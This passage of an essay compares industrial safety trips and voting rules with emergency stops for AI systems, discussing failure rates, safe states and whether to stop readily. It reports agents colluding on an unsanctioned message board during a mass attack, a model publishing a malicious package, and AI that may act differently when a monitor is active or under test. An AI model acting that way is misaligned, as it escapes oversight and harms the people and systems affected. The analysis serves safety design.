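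The Hugging Face attack was an unplanned test of what many similar agents do together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). Some 700 of about 1,200 agents joined in. That is more than half, and under the 3f + 1 rule a group of 1,200 can tolerate at most 399 faulty members. The comparison is rough because the proposal relies on isolating the modules from each other, whereas these agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, although they were supposed to be isolated too.

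Voting between models may still help against random faults, such as a failed server or one corrupted copy. If the models share an error from training, a simple limit that works on a different principle is likely to add more protection than a fourth model. In a plant, the safety instrumented system (SIS) has that role.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody has field failure rates for AI stops. The Norwegian handbook could pool records from many sites because a pressure transmitter stays much the same for years. AI developers replace their models within months, so a record gathered on one model may not apply to the next. OpenAI, for example, had planned to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra about a month after Astra's release began. Like the start-up accident counts, the incidents made public in 2026 come without the number of hours or runs in which nothing went wrong.

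The formulas for PFDavg also assume that demands arrive at random, regardless of the state of the protection. The timing of a pressure surge, for example, doesn't depend on whether the trip is in bypass. In the earlier example, a function in bypass for 1.6 days a year had an additional 0.4% chance of missing a random demand. If an AI system's behaviour depends on whether a monitor is active, or if someone attacking the system can choose the moment, the demand may come during those 1.6 days, when the chance of missing it is 100%. Designers then have to work from the moment when protection is weakest, rather than from the average. Proof tests are also affected, because an AI model, unlike a valve, may behave differently in a test and in an emergency.

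An emergency stop can also leave work unfinished. A training run has a nearly ideal safe state, because developers regularly save copies of the model and can go back to the last one. An agent halfway through moving a company's records from one system to another has no such state unless somebody designed the job so that it can be completed or undone. The effects of an operation can also outlast the stop, as heat remains in a vessel after the feed valve closes. In one of the breaches that Anthropic disclosed, its model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Switching off the model would not have removed the package from those systems.

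Finally, a missed stop can be far worse relative to a restart accident in an AI-run operation than in a plant. In the break-even model, a second channel caused 42 extra restarts for each accident it prevented. If a missed stop were more than 42 times as bad as a restart accident, the second channel would be worthwhile even if every extra restart ended in an accident. An AI system that could cause a disaster across many organisations might well exceed that ratio. But the 42 comes from illustrative failure rates for transmitters, and no one has the equivalent figures for AI.

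### Whether to stop readily

The case for stopping readily is strongest where the stopped system stays stable without intervention and restarting it does little harm. A paused training run doesn't cool unevenly, decompose or fill with liquid, though the pause loses computer time and delays the product. Willeke's advice to begin with low thresholds fits such a run better than it fits a refinery. Developers know least about a new model at the start, and the July incidents show how long misbehaviour can go on if no one stops it.

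One objection is that stopping a system can itself be hazardous once people depend on it. The dark junctions in San Francisco are a mild example. If an AI that schedules ambulances or balances a power grid were stopped, its work would immediately go undone, and the people who used to do it may no longer be available. Anyone able to trigger the stop could also cause an outage on purpose; the attackers in Saudi Arabia apparently caused one by accident. If most stops prove needless, staff may start to override them, although there is little direct evidence that this happens with process trips.

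AI developers also object that a competitor may carry on while they stop, a problem refineries don't face. Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its rivals. The objection applies to long, voluntary halts to a whole programme. It has little force against the kind of stop most like a trip, which is stopping a single run or agent for a day while someone finds out what it is doing.

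For systems that others rely on, a low threshold for stopping the AI makes sense only after the company running it has built and rehearsed the fallback. ENEOS Materials can disconnect its AI on a suspicion because a human operator can take over two valves and a separate SIS still protects the column. Waymo's cars had to wait for a person to answer, and on 20 December too few people were available to answer promptly.
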